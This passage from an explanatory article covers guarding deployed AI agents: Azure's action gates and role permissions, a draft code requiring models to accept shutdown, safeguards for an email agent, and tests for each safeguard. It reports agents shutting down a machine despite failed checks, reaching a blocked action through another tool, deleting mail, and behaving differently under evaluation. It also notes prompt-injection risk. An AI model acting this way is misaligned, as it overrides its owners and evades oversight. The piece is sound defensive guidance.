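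That rule treats restarting a spare test machine like restarting a critical database. Microsoft is therefore building a guard, outside the agent's reasoning, that scores each action by what it does, what it affects, and whether the evidence for it is current. Low-risk actions would run without approval, and actions with missing evidence would wait for a person. Mehta and Agarwal call this the least settled part of the design and give no error rates for it. A simpler gate would have been enough for the shutdown incident. Fixed code could block the shutdown of a machine until all five checks had recorded a pass.

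Because a whole team shares the agent, permissions also depend on who is asking. Readers can only observe. Users can chat with the agent but can't change its shared behaviour. Operators manage shared settings, and only administrators can approve high-privilege actions or delegate that power. The person's role determines which tools, memory and credentials are available before the model starts reasoning. The environment can narrow that person's authority, but the agent can never widen it, which is meant to prevent the confused deputy problem.

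The agent keeps considerable autonomy. An incident, a failed deployment or a schedule can trigger an investigation with nobody present. The agent then chooses its own tools, writes its own code and gathers evidence until it needs approval for a change.

Customers may get less protection than the article implies. According to Microsoft's documentation, the approval buttons cover only operations on Azure infrastructure. Unless the customer adds a check, the agent decides whether to send an email or post a message to colleagues based on its own reasoning and its written instructions. Customers can also choose an autonomous mode, in which the agent acts without waiting for approval. As of June, the default network setting was "Unrestricted", which Microsoft recommended only for short-term development or testing without sensitive data. The default may have changed by August, but a customer who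 never looked at the setting could have been exposed to a leak like the one with the screenshot.

Microsoft also reports that it recently closed a gap that let the agent take a blocked action by using a different tool. Microsoft is open about failures but gives no measurements, so its account is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often the new design prevents it.

### Microsoft's draft code for its models

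Microsoft also wants to change how its models behave. In September it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal describes in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules to finish it.

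Microsoft's draft is meant to become a training-based safeguard. Microsoft had not yet used it in training and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so nobody can yet measure its effect. Anthropic's experiment with impossible tasks gives some reason for optimism, because practice at accepting failure made a copy of Mythos 5 less prone to biased reasoning.

The code and the Azure design would cover different failures. In the shutdown incident, the agent had the permission it needed and no limit blocked it, but a model that put the rules ahead of the task should have stopped when the checks failed. In the expired-token case, the handles and the microVM now protect the credentials even if the model ignores every rule. The code also covers only Microsoft's models, so a deployer who uses another company's model can't rely on it.

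### Four rules for the email agent

To see how a deployer might divide the work among the three safeguards, suppose the owner of the email agent from the first section has four rules: the agent must not delete mail without approval, forward confidential mail, or send abusive replies, and it must be courteous.

| Rule | Main safeguard | Backup | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion without approval | A gate that holds each deletion until the owner approves it | A credential that can't delete mail permanently | The owner approves without reading and doesn't notice in time |
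| No forwarding of confidential mail | A gate that checks the content and recipients of all outgoing mail | Training to ignore planted instructions | Nobody marked the message as confidential |
| No abusive replies | The model's training | A second model that checks each reply | Abuse that only the recipient would recognise |
| Courteous tone | An instruction in the system prompt | The model's usual style | An occasional curt reply |

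The deletion gate has to cover moving a message to the trash, because that is what Yue's agent did. It should tie each approval to particular messages, so that approval to delete ten newsletters doesn't cover an eleventh email. The agent can propose the messages in a single list, since people read prompts less carefully after seeing many. With Gmail's broader scope as the backup, the owner can usually recover from a careless approval, although Gmail empties the trash after 30 days. The owner should also keep the written rule, because the agent then attempts fewer deletions and the gate interrupts less often.

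Confidential mail is harder to protect because an email agent combines three abilities that practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": it can access private data, read untrusted content, and communicate with outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal never to give one agent all three. For email, it suggests processing only messages from trusted senders, limiting which parts of the inbox the agent can reach, or allowing outgoing mail only to approved recipients. Each restriction weakens one of the three abilities and makes the agent less useful.

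For most people, the least annoying option is probably a list of approved recipients, with the gate requiring the owner's approval for any new address. The gate must check replies and new messages as well as forwards, because an agent can copy confidential text into any of them. It also needs labels showing which messages are confidential, because a check can't enforce a rule that depends on missing information, as Wu and Gong showed with the missing half of their records. If the rule belongs to an employer, the employer should control the labels and the list, since an employee who wants to leak a message would otherwise approve the new address.

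No permission setting can block only abusive replies, so deployers have to rely mainly on training to prevent them. A second model can check each reply before it goes out, although it may wrongly block one that quotes an insult from the other person. An owner who writes to customers might prefer to have the agent save drafts for the owner to send, but this loses much of the time the agent was meant to save.

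A written instruction is the best safeguard for a rule about tone, because tone is a matter of taste and the owner can change an instruction in a minute. An enforced check on courtesy would cause more trouble than the occasional curt email. Of the three safeguards, an instruction depends most on the model's compliance, but that is acceptable here because so little is at stake.

### Testing each safeguard alone

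An agent's good behaviour can hide a broken limit, so the owner of the email agent should test each safeguard separately, using a copy of the mailbox filled with invented messages.

Deployers can test an instruction by running the same tasks with and without it. The tools should be simulated ones that record each forbidden call and report that it succeeded, because the agent would learn of the rule from a real gate's refusals. The difference in the number of forbidden calls shows how much the instruction contributes. At least one inbox should be long enough to trigger compaction, and some tasks should include deletions the owner has approved, to check whether the agent needlessly refuses them. IMDA advises running tests several times, since an agent can behave differently on the same input.

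The runs without the instruction also test the model's training. If the agent tries to delete mail in 2% of tasks with the instruction and 30% without it, training is providing little protection and the owner is relying on the instruction staying in the model's input. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can change their behaviour when they recognise an evaluation, so these rates may be too low.

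Deployers can test the enforced limits by replacing the model with a short script that proposes the forbidden action every time. The harness receives the same kind of tool call either way. The script should try to remove messages through every tool that could do so. Microsoft's suggested review questions include whether the agent can achieve the same effect through another tool. The script should also make calls with no approval and calls with an approval for a different message. It should propose some permitted actions too, since a gate that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of forbidden ones.

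The tester should then switch off the approval service and check that the gate refuses every deletion. LatticeFlow AI's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a catalogue of the controls in Singapore's framework, lists this behaviour and also lists testing restrictions by attempting disallowed actions.

A test script tries only the routes its author thought of. If an agent has a command line or a browser, deployers should also have a capable model search for gaps in a sealed copy of the system, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do for their own sandboxes. The six agencies recommend regularly assessing whether an agent can bypass its safeguards, including monitors and human approval. To test a model that checks replies, deployers should instead run it on a set of abusive and harmless drafts and count how many abusive ones it misses and how many harmless ones it blocks.

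Testing the parts separately also makes it easier to interpret a test of the whole agent. Suppose the agent attempts a forbidden deletion in 10% of tasks, and the gate lets through 5% of the script's attempts. If the two failures are unrelated, about 5 tasks in 1,000 should end in a forbidden deletion. If 40 do, the agent is probably attempting the kinds of deletion that the gate misses, and the owner should look for what those cases have in common.

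Limits can also change between the test and the run. Before each run, the harness can try to permanently delete a dummy message, send mail to an unapproved test address, and contact an outside server that the agent has no reason to use. It should start the agent only if all three attempts fail. In the earlier harm calculation, the boundary had a 5% chance of being badly misconfigured. If this check caught nine in ten of those faults and the deployer fixed them, the expected number of harms for the agent with the policy in its prompt would fall from 88 to about 22.

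The full set of tests takes longer, so a deployer might repeat it only after a change. IMDA recommends deciding in advance which changes should trigger a review, and LatticeFlow AI's catalogue lists model updates and tool changes as triggers. A deployer that switches to a new model needs to retest the limits as well as the model's behaviour, because the new model may find a gap that the old one never did.
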